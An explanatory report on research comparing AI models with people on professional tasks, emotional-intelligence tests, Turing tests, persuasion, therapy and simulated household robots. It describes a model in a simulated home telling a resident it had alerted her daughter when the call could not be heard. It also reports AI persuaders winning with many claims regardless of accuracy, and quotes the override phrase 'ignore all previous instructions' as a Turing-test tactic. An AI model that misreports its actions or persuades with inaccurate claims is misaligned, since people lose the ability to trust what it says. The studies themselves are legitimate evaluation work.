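Clients expect an accountant to get every tax return right, including unusual ones. Results on repeated attempts suggest that AI isn't yet this dependable. IBTimes UK describes a test with questions that a financial analyst might answer from real spreadsheets and reports. According to OpenAI, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of them correctly on all five attempts.

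A model that answers 62.5% of questions correctly on all five attempts has a single-attempt success rate between 62.5% and 92.5%. The rate is 62.5% if the model always fails the other 37.5% of questions, and 92.5% if it gets each of them right four times out of five (62.5 + 0.8 × 37.5). In the second case, an ordinary benchmark score would look excellent, but on more than a third of the questions, whether the client got a correct answer would depend on which attempt they received.

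AI also often fails tests that require a whole piece of work to be right. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6 Astra met every requirement on only 31% of its attempts at a test of reasoning about professional documents. In a test of legal assignments, an invented citation or other serious factual error reduces the score to zero. OpenAI says that GPT-6.2 Astra passed more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on that test, which implies that Fable 5.2, the leader on the Remote Labor Index, passed less than half the time. None of these figures comes with a human baseline, so they show that AI is unreliable but not how much less reliable it is than a professional.

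Epoch AI made a more direct comparison by giving six models tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. One research organisation does not represent the full range of professions, but the result is recent and includes the two models that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

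Higher scores on the existing tests wouldn't answer the question either. Brand and Burnham (2026) argue in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in GDPval and the Remote Labor Index are too self-contained to show that AI could take over a profession from start to finish. A tax adviser, for example, has to remember what a client said last year and notice when this year's figures don't fit. The Remote Labor Index also leaves out any project that involves dealing with the client directly.

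As of the end of 2026, AI has reached expert level on questions with checkable answers, but not in dependable work across a whole profession. The evidence on open-ended research is disputed.

A fair comparison with robots uses tests in which both sides have to finish whole jobs. On such tests, the figures are 41% for AI on freelance projects and 56% for Figure's household robot on chores. Comparing the robot's 56% with the 97.6% on FrontierMath instead makes thinking look far ahead. The whole-job figures don't put robots in front, because the robot had only three chores to learn, while the freelance projects came from 23 kinds of work and had to meet a paid professional's standard.

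## Written tests of emotional and social understanding

Psychologists have written tests of how well someone understands other people, and researchers now give them to language models. Freelance projects and household chores show little about this ability. The models easily beat the average person on some of these tests but do badly on newer ones.

### How psychologists test emotional ability

Some psychologists treat emotional intelligence as part of personality and measure it with questionnaires. Questionnaires don't work for a chatbot, which can describe itself as warm and patient regardless of how it behaves. Other psychologists treat emotional intelligence as an ability, like arithmetic, and test it with problems. They usually base these on the four-branch model of John Mayer, Peter Salovey and David Caruso. The branches are perceiving emotions, using them to help with thinking (such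 as saving proofreading for a sombre mood), understanding what causes them and how they change, and managing them in oneself and others.

In one typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and test-takers choose whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The answer is relief, which people feel when something bad goes away. The question comes from a test based on appraisal theory, which holds that people's emotions depend on how they judge events in relation to their goals.

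Other tests use a panel of experts to choose the right answers, or they use consensus scoring, in which an answer earns more points the more people in a large sample chose it. Consensus scoring would suit language models very well, because they learn to predict what people usually write and so could outscore most people by giving the most popular answers. For example, if 60% of people choose answer A, 25% choose B and 15% choose C, and each answer earns its percentage in points, the most popular answer earns 60 points, while the average person gets 44.5 (0.6 × 60 + 0.25 × 25 + 0.15 × 15).

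### Five tests on which models beat people

In the best-known comparison, *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025), Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro gave five tests to ChatGPT-4, ChatGPT-o1, Copilot 365, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3. None of the tests uses consensus scoring. Each model took each test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The human scores come from the studies in which the tests' creators first tried them out, mostly on students.

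| Test | Task | Basis for the right answer | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEM | Choose the best action for someone in a bad situation | Expert judgement | 52% | 78% |
| STEU | Work out what someone feels, or what caused a feeling | Appraisal theory | 60% | 78% |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | Research on the signs of each emotion | 67% | 85% |
| GECo Regulation | Choose the thoughts you would have in a stressful moment at work | Research on helpful and harmful ways of coping | 56% | 86% |
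| GECo Management | Choose what you would do about a colleague's or client's emotion | Conflict-management theory | 45% | 75% |

The models averaged 81% and the people 56%, and all six models beat the human average on every test. Questions that were harder for people were usually harder for the models too, which is the opposite of what Moravec's paradox would lead us to expect.

The lead was largest, at 30 points, on the two GECo tests, but in these people say what they themselves would think or do. Someone who knows that blaming herself won't help may admit that she would do it anyway, and lose points for answering honestly. People scored 56% on the Regulation test, where picking two of the four thoughts at random would earn 50% on average. Their score therefore probably reflects how they react under stress more than what they know about coping with it.

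The choice of people also affected the human score on one test. Adults whom Schlegel and colleagues later recruited online scored 54% on GECo Management, nine points more than the original sample. But another group of online adults did no better than the original sample on GECo Regulation, so weak comparison groups don't explain all of AI's lead.

Memorisation doesn't fully explain the models' scores either. Anyone can find the full STEM, STEU and GEMOK questions online, so the models may have seen them in training. The GECo Regulation questions are under copyright and harder to find, yet the models scored higher on them than on any other test.

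To test more strictly what a model knows about emotions, the researchers had ChatGPT-4 write 105 new questions and their answers. People who compared these with the originals judged only 12% to be close matches. Another 467 people took both versions and averaged 62% on the old questions and 63% on the new ones, but their scores on some individual tests differed widely between versions. They got 93% on the new STEM questions, compared with 69% on a short form of the original, so the model had made them far too easy. On the new GEMOK stories, their scores fell from 68% to 47%. The model also wrote the answer key, so the lower score could mean that its questions were harder or that some of its answers were wrong.

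Other studies of models from this period had similar results. *Large language models can outperform humans in social situational judgments* (Mittelstädt, Maier and colleagues, 2024) reported that models could judge social situations better than people. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) found that GPT-4o scored 80% on the STEU. However, *The Personalization Trap* (2025) reported that a model's emotional reasoning can change with what it remembers about the user, even on questions whose right answers should be the same for everyone.

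Nobody seems to have published a rerun of the five tests with the leading models of 2026. A rerun might not reveal much, since the models of 2024 already scored near the maximum on some of the tests.

### A harder test in two languages

Models scored much lower on FACET, a test published in May 2026. *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on 480 items in both Chinese and English. The 300 items with a right answer cover open and hidden emotions, predicting how someone will feel, choosing a tactful response, and judging how serious a psychological crisis is. For the other 180, the models wrote replies to people who were upset, and a judge compared the replies in pairs. The table shows four of the nine models.

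| Model | Items with a right answer, Chinese / English | Hidden emotions, English | Rank for replies, Chinese / English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.3% / 57.4% | 38.3% | 3rd / 7th |
| GPT-5 | 63.0% / 53.8% | 31.9% | 9th / 8th |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 54.2% / 49.7% | 30.8% | 1st / 5th |
| Kimi K2 | 51.8% / 46.9% | 23.3% | 2nd / 1st |

GPT-5 was among the best models at identifying emotions but among the worst at replying to them. When the judge picked a winner between GPT-5 and Kimi K2 in English, it chose GPT-5 1.4% of the time. In one Chinese item, a woman has cooked an anniversary dinner, and her husband comes home late without a gift, although he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. Doubao's reply addressed that contrast. GPT-5 briefly acknowledged her feelings, then offered communication techniques and a list of options.

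Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the replies and was also one of the models tested. It wasn't shown which model had written each reply, and it doesn't seem to have favoured its own, which it ranked last in English for helping people manage their emotions. Its agreement with three psychology experts was 0.64, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so it was a reasonable but inexact substitute for them.

The judge's instructions matter more than its possible bias. It was told to penalise lists, stiff phrasing and English replies of more than 300 words, which lowers the score of a model that writes like a consultant. GPT-5 came second when the judge considered only how well the English replies helped people cope, so its low overall rank reflects its style more than its advice. Some upset people want practical help, and nobody who was upset rated the replies.

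The ranking included only AI models, so it can't show how any of them compares with a friend. The items with right answers have no human baseline either. No model identified more than 38.3% of the hidden emotions correctly in English, but an ordinary adult might not have done any better. Models chose from a list of 62 emotions, so random guessing would usually score below 2%.

### Whose answer is right?

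Some of FACET's official answers are debatable. In one item, Mary has caught her husband deleting his messages to an ex-girlfriend. She remarks that he and his ex are chatting happily and asks, in the English version, "do you want me to avoid it?" The official answer for her hidden emotion is dissatisfaction or anger, but the list also includes resentment, jealousy, humiliation and contempt, and Mary could easily feel any of them. Her question also reads like a literal translation of a sarcastic offer to leave them alone to chat, which makes the sarcasm harder to notice.

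Language may have affected many of the scores. On the same items, GPT-5 identified 57.6% of the hidden emotions in Chinese but only 31.9% in English. Lv and colleagues checked the translations by translating them back, but they had chosen the 62 emotions partly for their relevance to Chinese. A label such as "grievance" may be a much more obvious choice in one language than in the other.

The questions about tact are even more open to argument. In one, a best man sees the groom behave promiscuously at the bachelor party. The day before the wedding, the bride, a close friend of his, asks whether he noticed anything unusual. The official answer is to advise her to postpone the wedding if she has serious doubts. Many sensible people would instead suggest that she talk to the groom, which is one of the answers marked wrong. Some would say that a close friend owes her the truth.

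Real people's emotions pose a similar problem. Herbert, Sun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gender Bias in Emotion Recognition by Large Language Models* that researchers often can't find out what someone truly felt, so tests of emotion recognition measure agreement with labels chosen by observers. These labels can reflect the observers' biases. In a 1976 experiment, people who watched the same infant's reaction tended to call it anger if they thought the child was a boy and fear if they thought it was a girl. A model tested against such observers' labels would have to repeat their mistake to get a perfect score.

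### Stories about false beliefs

Tests of theory of mind avoid part of this problem, because simple questions about what a character believes have answers that follow from the story. Suppose Ana leaves her keys in a bowl and goes for a walk. While she is out, Ben moves them to a drawer. Where will Ana look when she gets back? The answer is the bowl, because she doesn't know that Ben moved them. Most three-year-olds say the drawer, because they don't yet separate what they know from what Ana knows, but children usually get it right by about age five.

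In a harder version, Ana saw Ben through the window without his noticing, so she will look in the drawer, but Ben will expect her to look in the bowl.

Stories like this are all over the internet, so a model can sometimes pass by recognising the plot. In 2023 the psychologist Tomer Ullman made small changes to some of these stories that should have changed the answers. In one, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". Normally she would believe the label, but Ullman made the bag transparent, so she could see the popcorn. GPT-3.5 still predicted that she would think the bag contained chocolate.

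Later models do better. Lv and colleagues cite research in which models reason well about layers of belief but still have trouble with social blunders and indirect remarks. The hidden emotions in FACET pose a similar problem, since a model has to work out what someone means when their words suggest something else.

### Emotions in group scenes

A newer test, *AffToM* (Hu, Jin and colleagues, November 2026), combines false beliefs with emotions. It has 1,922 questions about 258 videos, mostly short dramas and clips from films and television. In one, a wife sees a forged medical report and wrongly concludes that her husband is infertile. He realises what she believes and thinks that she feels wronged. Later he watches her discover the genuine report and expects her to feel disbelief and guilt. To answer correctly, a model has to keep track of what she believes, what he thinks she believes,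 and how he thinks she feels.

GPT-5.5, the strongest model tested, got 52% of these group questions right, or 57% with subtitles, while people got 85% right. The questions had four options, so guessing would get about 25% right. On questions about a single character's mind, such as hidden intentions or personality, GPT-5.5 scored 72% without subtitles, and people scored above 90%.

The models tended to use information that a character didn't have yet, which is the same mistake as saying that Ana will look in the drawer. They did better on questions about how people felt after a secret came out than on questions about how they felt before.

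The human baseline comes from only five graduate students, who answered 50 questions each. They had backgrounds in computer science and related research, so they don't represent the general public. Even so, a gap of about 30 points is too large to be sampling error.

But the comparison wasn't quite fair to the models. They saw 64 still frames from each video, or about one every six seconds for a video of average length. The students presumably watched the videos normally, so they could hear a voice crack or see a glance that fell between two frames. The way the researchers selected questions also widened the gap. An automatic filter removed questions that a model could answer from the text alone, which lowered the models' scores. Student reviewers then removed questions whose answers they found unconvincing, which probably raised the human scores.

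The gap may not last long, either. Hu and colleagues trained a small model on thousands of similar questions, and its score on the group questions rose from 37% to 51%, just below GPT-5.5's 52%. Part of that gain could come from learning the style of the questions, but the model also improved by about five to seven points on four other sets of questions. Models stronger than GPT-5.5 have also come out, so its score is already out of date as a measure of AI in general.

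### Why the results conflict

The five older tests suggest that AI understands emotions better than most people do, while FACET and AffToM suggest that it often misses what matters. Much of the conflict comes from the format of the questions. Suppose a model correctly works out that someone is cross but can't tell whether to call it anger, annoyance or irritability. If only one of these is among five options, the model will get the question right every time. FACET's list contains all three, so a model with the same understanding has to guess and will be right a third of the time.

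The older tests also describe the clues openly. In a GEMOK story about a concert, Rachel's heart beats faster, she closes her eyes and she wishes the moment could last forever. In FACET's hidden-emotion items, the character often uses sarcasm or politeness to hide a feeling. AffToM doesn't describe the clues, so the model has to find them in the pictures.

Of the three sets of results, only FACET's has no human scores. Low model scores on FACET therefore can't show that models are worse than people, and they don't contradict the older result. AffToM's results do contradict it, at least for emotions in group scenes, though part of the gap between models and people comes from giving the models still frames.

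By early 2025, AI had probably overtaken the average adult at reasoning about clearly described emotions. In 2026, it was still behind at following several people's feelings on video. Nobody can say whether AI or people are better at recognizing hidden emotions in text until people have taken the same test.

### What a written test can establish

A high score shows that a model knows a lot about what causes emotions and what helps with them. Schlegel and colleagues argue that an AI system needs this knowledge to be useful in emotional situations. The knowledge is particularly relevant to chatbots, because they mostly communicate with people in writing.

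Written tests leave out much of the work of understanding people, because the question writer has already noticed that something is wrong, picked out the details that matter and asked about them. A friend at a noisy dinner has to notice unprompted that someone has gone quiet. Parks, Atluru and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* that a text-only test measures skill with emotional language, not emotional ability as a whole, because people also express feelings through their faces, voices, timing and movements.

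A single answer also can't show whether a model can calm an argument or recover after saying the wrong thing. FACET's replies are closer to real support than multiple-choice answers are, but most of its scenarios involve only one reply. GPT-5's results suggest that a model that chooses the kindest response from a list may not write one like it when someone in distress messages it. To find out whether AI can comfort people as well as an ordinary adult can, researchers have to test it in conversations with people.

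These tests also can't show whether a model feels anything, since they don't measure feeling even in people. A model that scores 75% on GECo Management may have no emotions, even though it outscores students with real emotions, who averaged 45%. Parks and colleagues leave aside the question of whether models feel anything because they see no reason to think AI systems are conscious and no clear way to check.

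## Experiments in live and simulated interaction

Someone who knows the kindest thing to say may still say it at the wrong moment or to the wrong person. To test whether AI can apply its knowledge of people, researchers have placed it in written conversations with real people and in simulated homes with simulated residents. It does very well in the conversations and less well in the homes.

### Passing for a person

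In the original Turing test, proposed by Alan Turing in 1950, a judge exchanges written messages with a person and a machine that both claim to be the person. The machine passes if judges can't reliably tell which is which. Jones and Bergen (*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, 2025) ran this test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each judge chatted with both at once on a split screen for up to five minutes, then said which was human. Over 1,023 games, judges picked OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time and Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B 56% of the time.

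Both models had instructions to play an introverted young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without these instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its games. GPT-4o, which also played without them, won 21%, about the same as the 23% for ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s.

A machine that imitated people perfectly would win half the time. One that wins 73% of the time must show the signs of humanity that judges look for more often than people do. Judges most often cited style as their reason, such as a typo or a casual turn of phrase. In half the games they asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences, but questions about human experience were among the least effective at exposing the machine. Judges did best when they said something bizarre or told their partner to ignore all previous instructions.

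The result is still an advance on the year before. In Jones and Bergen (2024), *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, each judge talked to only one partner, and judges thought GPT-4 was human 54% of the time and real people were human 67% of the time. But five minutes of small talk makes few social demands, because a partner doesn't have to win the judge's trust, settle a disagreement or remember anything the next day.

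### Persuading one person at a time

Persuasion is a harder test because the other person has to change their mind. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. A typical discussion in the first experiment lasted 14 minutes. The table shows how many points further participants moved than a control group that chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

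| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers, typically with about 10,000 conversations behind them | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 online workers who did best in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

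The last figure for AI's lead compares the coached debaters only with the AI in their own experiment. Measured the same way, AI led the debaters by 6.0 points before they were coached.

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the topics, got about eight hours of paid research time and competed for a top prize of £1,000. Their coaching let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have said at any point in their old conversations. Afterwards they improved by about one point, which could easily be chance. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

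AI's lead in persuasion seems to come from how much it writes. It produced an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the coached debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length, it persuaded people as much as the debaters did. It also made fewer factual claims, down from about 37 per conversation to 12.

Claims could persuade people without being true. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and people's sense that their partner was making things up was almost unrelated to how much of what the partner said was false.

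So AI's lead over the best debaters comes more from its typing speed than from its insight into people. But the social milestone compares AI with ordinary adults, and on this task AI meets it even without the extra speed. The slowed-down AI matched the coached debaters, who moved people about twice as far as the random online workers did.

In the fourth experiment, which used real money, participants talked to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a British firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI increased donations by an average of 21 pence and the canvassers by less than 7 pence. Participants also rated the AI as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to.

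Professional fundraisers usually meet donors face to face, so typing prevents them from using their voice, expression and physical presence. The comparison is a fair test of persuasion by text, but they might do much better in person.

Most of the effect also faded. Five to ten months later, AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. After about four and a half months, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating.

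Persuading a stranger by text is only a small part of social ability. The persuader has one goal, doesn't have to give anything up, and never has to deal with the person again. In a workplace, people might start to avoid a colleague who answered every objection with dozens of factual claims, even if he won the argument. Negotiation also requires working out what the other side would accept, and group decisions require a proposal that several people can live with.

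### Comfort from a machine

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz et al., 2025) reports a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot, in 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the rest joined a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard 27-point questionnaire fell by an average of 6.1 points with the chatbot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Users rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients usually rate their bond with a human therapist.

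The trial is good evidence that Therabot helped people more than waiting did. It is weaker evidence about emotional ability, because it didn't compare Therabot with a human therapist or an untrained friend. Therabot used established therapeutic techniques, some of which help people even when they come from a workbook. Staff also monitored the conversations for safety, so Therabot wasn't working entirely alone.

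Other experiments have tested how much the source of comfort matters. In *AI can help people feel heard, but an AI label diminishes this impact* (2024), Yin, Jia and Wakslak found that replies written by AI made people feel more heard than replies written by other people. But people felt less heard when they thought a reply came from AI. Rubin and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, gave people AI-written replies and varied only the supposed author. Across nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, people found the replies more empathetic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

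Persuasion seems to work differently. Hackenburg and colleagues cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated didn't make them less persuasive. This makes sense because the quality of an argument about housing policy doesn't depend on who makes it. But a message of sympathy also shows that somebody thought about you and spent time on you, which a chatbot's message can't show.

This raises the question of whether a test for the emotional milestone should tell recipients who wrote the reply. If it does, it measures what they think of machines as well as how well the system chooses its words. A system could then fail one year and pass the next without changing, because people had got used to chatbots. It is therefore better to hide the author when testing ability, but a test of how much comfort people get in practice should reveal it.

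However, some parts of a relationship are abilities. A good friend remembers that your mother was ill last month, notices that you always joke when you're worried, and apologises after misjudging your mood. A system can do these things well or badly whatever people think of machines, so the milestone should include conversations that continue over several weeks.

### Difficult partners

*Social Veil* (Xuan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined conversations in which one side is hard to understand, whereas participants in a paid experiment usually try to make themselves understood. Pairs of language models acted out 720 social scenes by text. In three-quarters of the scenes, one model played a character who spoke vaguely, followed different cultural conventions or was too upset to explain themselves. An AI judge scored how well the two understood each other by the end, from 1 to 5.

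With GPT-4o-mini as the partner, mutual understanding fell from 4.6 in ordinary scenes to 1.8 with a vague speaker, 2.4 with a cultural mismatch and 2.0 with an upset speaker. Upset speakers damaged the relationship between the two characters the most. Telling the partner to ask clarifying questions and confirm its understanding helped very little.

Some of this decline was unavoidable, because the difficult model was instructed to block understanding in ways such as refusing to confirm what it meant. Even a patient person might fail to reach an understanding with someone who did that. No people took the partner's role for comparison, and the four models tested were all small or old by 2026 standards. The experiment identifies a weakness in tests with cooperative partners, but the leading models may handle difficult conversations much better than the models tested.

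### Success without foresight

An AI assistant can get a good deal in a negotiation without predicting how the other side will react. *The Social World Model Evaluation Gap* (Jiang and Wang, 2026) looked for experiments that test the prediction itself. To qualify, an experiment had to set the system's move, record a real person's response, and score a forecast of that response.

The researchers classified the main experiment in each of 106 works published since 1999. Nine of these experiments measured a real person's response to a move chosen by the system or the experimenter. Two of the nine, one on a teaching game and the other on trust in robots, also scored a forecast. The researchers also checked every experiment in 25 works on language models, and none qualified.

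Records of past conversations can't fully replace such an experiment. People may make concessions when they already expect a deal. A model trained on transcripts may therefore learn that agreement tends to follow concessions, and could wrongly predict that a concession would rescue a negotiation that is going badly.

Jiang and Wang propose a test that avoids this problem. At a chosen point in a negotiation, the system forecasts how likely the other person is to accept after a concession and how likely after the same offer with a reason. A coin toss then decides which message the person receives. The system's forecasts must be more accurate than those of two simpler models, one given the conversation but not the message, and the other given only each message's average success rate.

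The count comes from a sample that doesn't cover the whole field, and only a targeted search found the two qualifying studies. Still, the count helps in interpreting the persuasion results. An AI system that makes 37 claims doesn't need to know which will convince a particular person, because one of them may work anyway. That method would be of little use with a grieving colleague, because one wrong sentence can outweigh several good ones.

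Accurate forecasts don't guarantee good results either. In the teaching-game study, a model that predicted learners better led to a less effective teaching strategy. The social milestone requires reaching a goal without breaking a group's norms, so forecasting should be a separate measure and not a condition for passing.

### A week in a simulated household

*LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) is the most detailed recent test of social judgement in a home. AI models control a simulated household robot through 750 scored episodes, spread over six simulated weeks. The model receives pictures from the robot's position and the residents' words, then chooses from commands such as speaking, searching a room or handing over an object. The three general weeks cover 15 social skills, including keeping secrets, repairing mistakes and knowing when to stay out of a conversation.

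In one episode, the robot is keeping a secret for Margaret, whose old friend is planning a visit. Her husband, Arthur, asks whether a friend is coming. He wants the robot to get the blue guest towel ready if so and put it away if not. Either action would answer his question, so the robot has to leave the towel where it is and neither reveal nor deny the visit.

| Model | What it did | Result |
|---|---|---|
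| GPT-6 Astra | Suggested that Arthur check with Margaret, and left the towel in place | Pass |
| Gemma 4 26B | Wrote that it wasn't authorised to discuss Margaret's plans, but never used the command for speaking | Fail |
| GPT-4o | Wrote that the friend was coming, also without speaking, and moved the towel to the living room | Fail |
| Gemma 4 31B | Said that it knew of no planned visits, and put the towel on a shelf | Fail |

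The episode tests memory, discretion and theory of mind together, because the robot must keep track of what Arthur doesn't know. It also shows how hard tact is to score. Gemma 4 26B's sentence would have revealed to Arthur that Margaret had plans worth hiding, yet the AI judge counted it as the right idea badly carried out.

Over all 750 episodes, GPT-6 Astra passed 83.5%, Claude Fable 5.2 passed 82.0% and GPT-4o passed 24.3%. Part of GPT-4o's low score comes from the mistake it made in the towel episode, writing replies that nobody could hear. The researchers also measured how often a model aimed at an appropriate response, whether or not it carried it out. Weighted by the number of episodes, that figure is about 89% for Astra and 53% for GPT-4o. GPT-4o therefore has worse social judgement than Astra, but the gap is much smaller than the gap in pass rates.

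The best models from six developers performed quite differently on skills that sound similar. Their average pass rate was 87.4% for remembering facts about residents and 66.1% for theory of mind. For example, a model might remember that someone moved a box to the study but not realise that Emily still thinks it is in the hall. Theory-of-mind scores ranged from 26.7% to 86.7%, so the best model did much better than the average.

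Nobody knows how an ordinary adult would score, because no one took the test in the robot's place. People only reviewed the scenarios and checked a sample of the AI judge's decisions. The designers wanted each episode to have one appropriate outcome, but sensible people might sometimes choose another. In one episode, the doorbell rings while Arthur is watching television. The robot is supposed to turn the television off so that he can answer the door, but all six leading models other than GPT-4o went to the door instead, as many helpful house guests would.

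The score also depends heavily on the software around the model. With a minimal connection to the robot, GPT-5.6 Sol passed an average of 46.2% of the episodes in the three general weeks. Better-organised commands, a searchable memory and clearer instructions raised this to 79.5%. Improving the commands helped most, partly because the model then spoke aloud when it needed to.

The simulation makes the robot's job easier than it would be in a real home. The software identifies each speaker and carries out each movement, so the model doesn't have to control a hand. Simulated time stops while the model generates a response, so its delays can't create awkward silences. Another language model plays the residents, mostly by choosing from reactions written in advance.

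Each episode also starts from a record in which the robot has always behaved correctly. A real robot's mistakes, such as revealing a secret, would affect its later interactions. If a robot handled each situation correctly 83.5% of the time and its errors were independent, it would have about a 16% chance (0.835^10) of handling ten situations without a mistake.

All five authors are affiliated with LUDO Robotics, which has a commercial interest in the subject, but their results do not favor their own product. The model they trained on social situations had a pass rate of 52.9%, well below those of the leading systems.

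### From a belief to a gesture

In LUDIUS, a model can turn a correct idea into action with a simple command. People also influence each other by where they look, how they move and what their faces show. *Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) tested whether models can coordinate these signals in a game with two characters and two boxes. One character knows which box contains a reward and has to help or mislead the other. Over ten rounds, both can move, turn and change expression, and in every third round they can also speak. The other character gets whichever box it ends up nearer to.

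To mislead the second character, the first has to work out what the second will infer from its behaviour, then walk towards the empty box, look at it and say something that fits. If it stares at the full box while walking to the empty one, it might give the trick away.

The researchers ran 200 games with each of 11 models that handle both pictures and text. Most of the models failed at the start because their movements and gaze didn't point clearly to either box. One of the larger models sent clear signals in the helpful games, but the second character's choices were almost unrelated to those signals. Telling a model to take the other character's beliefs into account didn't reliably change its behaviour in the expected way.

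The researchers built a system with a separate component for tracking beliefs, and it succeeded at both sending and reading signals. This shows that the game can be won, but not that other systems need such a component, since the researchers designed theirs for this kind of reasoning. The ordinary models were all open ones with at most about 15 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading systems. No people played the game, so the experiment is useful for testing the step from tracking beliefs to acting on them, but provides little evidence of how close the best AI of 2026 is to an ordinary adult.

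### Groups and shared rooms

AI's best results come from text conversations with one person. It scores lower in simulated homes, and lower still when several residents are involved. In LUDIUS, the best pass rate was 92% in the week with Margaret and Arthur and 77% in the week about people with competing wishes. But a household adds both people and physical space, so it's unclear which of the two lowers the scores.

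An earlier experiment separates them better. In *S3IT*, Sun, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked models to seat a group of simulated guests by interviewing each one, exploring the rooms and assigning chairs. A guest might want to see the television, sit beside a classmate or avoid a relative after a quarrel. Three people did ten of the same tasks, and the table compares them with the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro.

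| What the seating plan had to satisfy | People | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Wishes about the room, such as a view of the television | 90.6 | 36.3 |
| Wishes about company, such as sitting with family | 77.9 | 51.0 |
| Conflicts between guests | 89.8 | 89.3 |
| Overall | 84.7 | 41.4 |

The model kept quarrelling guests apart as well as people did, but often seated guests in places that didn't match their wishes about the room. The scoring formula exaggerates the difference, because a plan that meets half the wishes in a category earns only about 7 points out of 100, and one that meets 80% earns about 58.

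The researchers then gave some models a correct description of the room, so they didn't have to work it out from pictures. On the full set of 70 tasks, Gemini's overall score rose from 47.8 to 74.8, and that of OpenAI's o3 from 43.1 to 79.8. Their scores for company and conflicts also rose, since seating two friends together requires knowing which chairs are next to each other. Much of what looked like poor social ability was therefore difficulty working out the layout of the room.

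These models were from 2025, and the guests stated their wishes and quarrels when asked. Real groups are harder to read because people hide grudges and change their minds. In the LUDIUS week about competing wishes, most of the leading models chose the wrong aim more often than in the general weeks, so people also cause some of the difficulty. GPT-6 Astra was an exception. It aimed at the right response in 90% of those episodes, about as often as elsewhere, but passed only 77%. A text conversation between AI and several real people would test the effect of a group without adding a physical room.

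In another LUDIUS episode, a sensible plan fails because of distance. Nadia, who uses a wheelchair, feels shaky and dizzy and asks for something sweet, while her daughter Claire is in a bedroom out of earshot. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 both brought Nadia an apple and called Claire to come and check on her. Claire would have got the message in a group chat, but they called from too far away for her to hear. Fable still told Nadia that it had let her daughter know.

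## Robot experiments and benchmarks

In the simulated homes, software carried out every movement once the model had chosen a command. A real robot also has to work out the movements. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, the roboticist Benjie Holson says that a few years ago language models could list the steps for making tea, but that picking up the teapot and filling it is the hard part.

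### How a robot learns a task

Most robots that handle household objects learn by copying people. Holson describes the usual method in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. A person controls the robot remotely (teleoperation), either by moving a second copy of the robot, whose movements the first one mirrors, or by using a virtual-reality headset. The person repeats a 10-to-30-second activity hundreds of times while the robot records its camera images and movements. Developers then train a neural network to produce similar movements from similar images.

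The network is usually a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Developers often start with a model that has already learned from pictures and text, so it has some knowledge of objects such as teapots before the first demonstration. They train it on movements from many tasks and then fine-tune it, or train it further, on demonstrations of the task they want done.

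When the robot works alone, the model takes the latest camera images and outputs a short sequence of movements, often about a second long. The robot carries it out, and the model then uses new images to output the next sequence. This lets the model correct small mistakes, such as stopping the gripper a centimetre short of a handle.

Errors build up in two ways. During each run the robot acts on an old picture, so if a cup slips, the arm keeps moving as if it hadn't. A mistake can also put the robot in a situation the demonstrations never covered. Skilled operators rarely drop a knife, so the recordings contain few examples of picking it up again, and the robot's next movement may make things worse.

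Long tasks give these errors more chances to occur. Figure claims that its Helix 02 system completed a four-minute household task of 61 actions without help, according to *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain*. If every action must work the first time and failures are independent, a robot needs a success rate of 98.9% per action to finish half its attempts (0.989^61 is about 0.5). A robot that can recover from errors such as a dropped plate can finish as many attempts with a lower success rate per action. Reinforcement learning can teach recovery, and the American start-up Physical Intelligence introduced a method for this in November 2025.

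### Running is easier than handling

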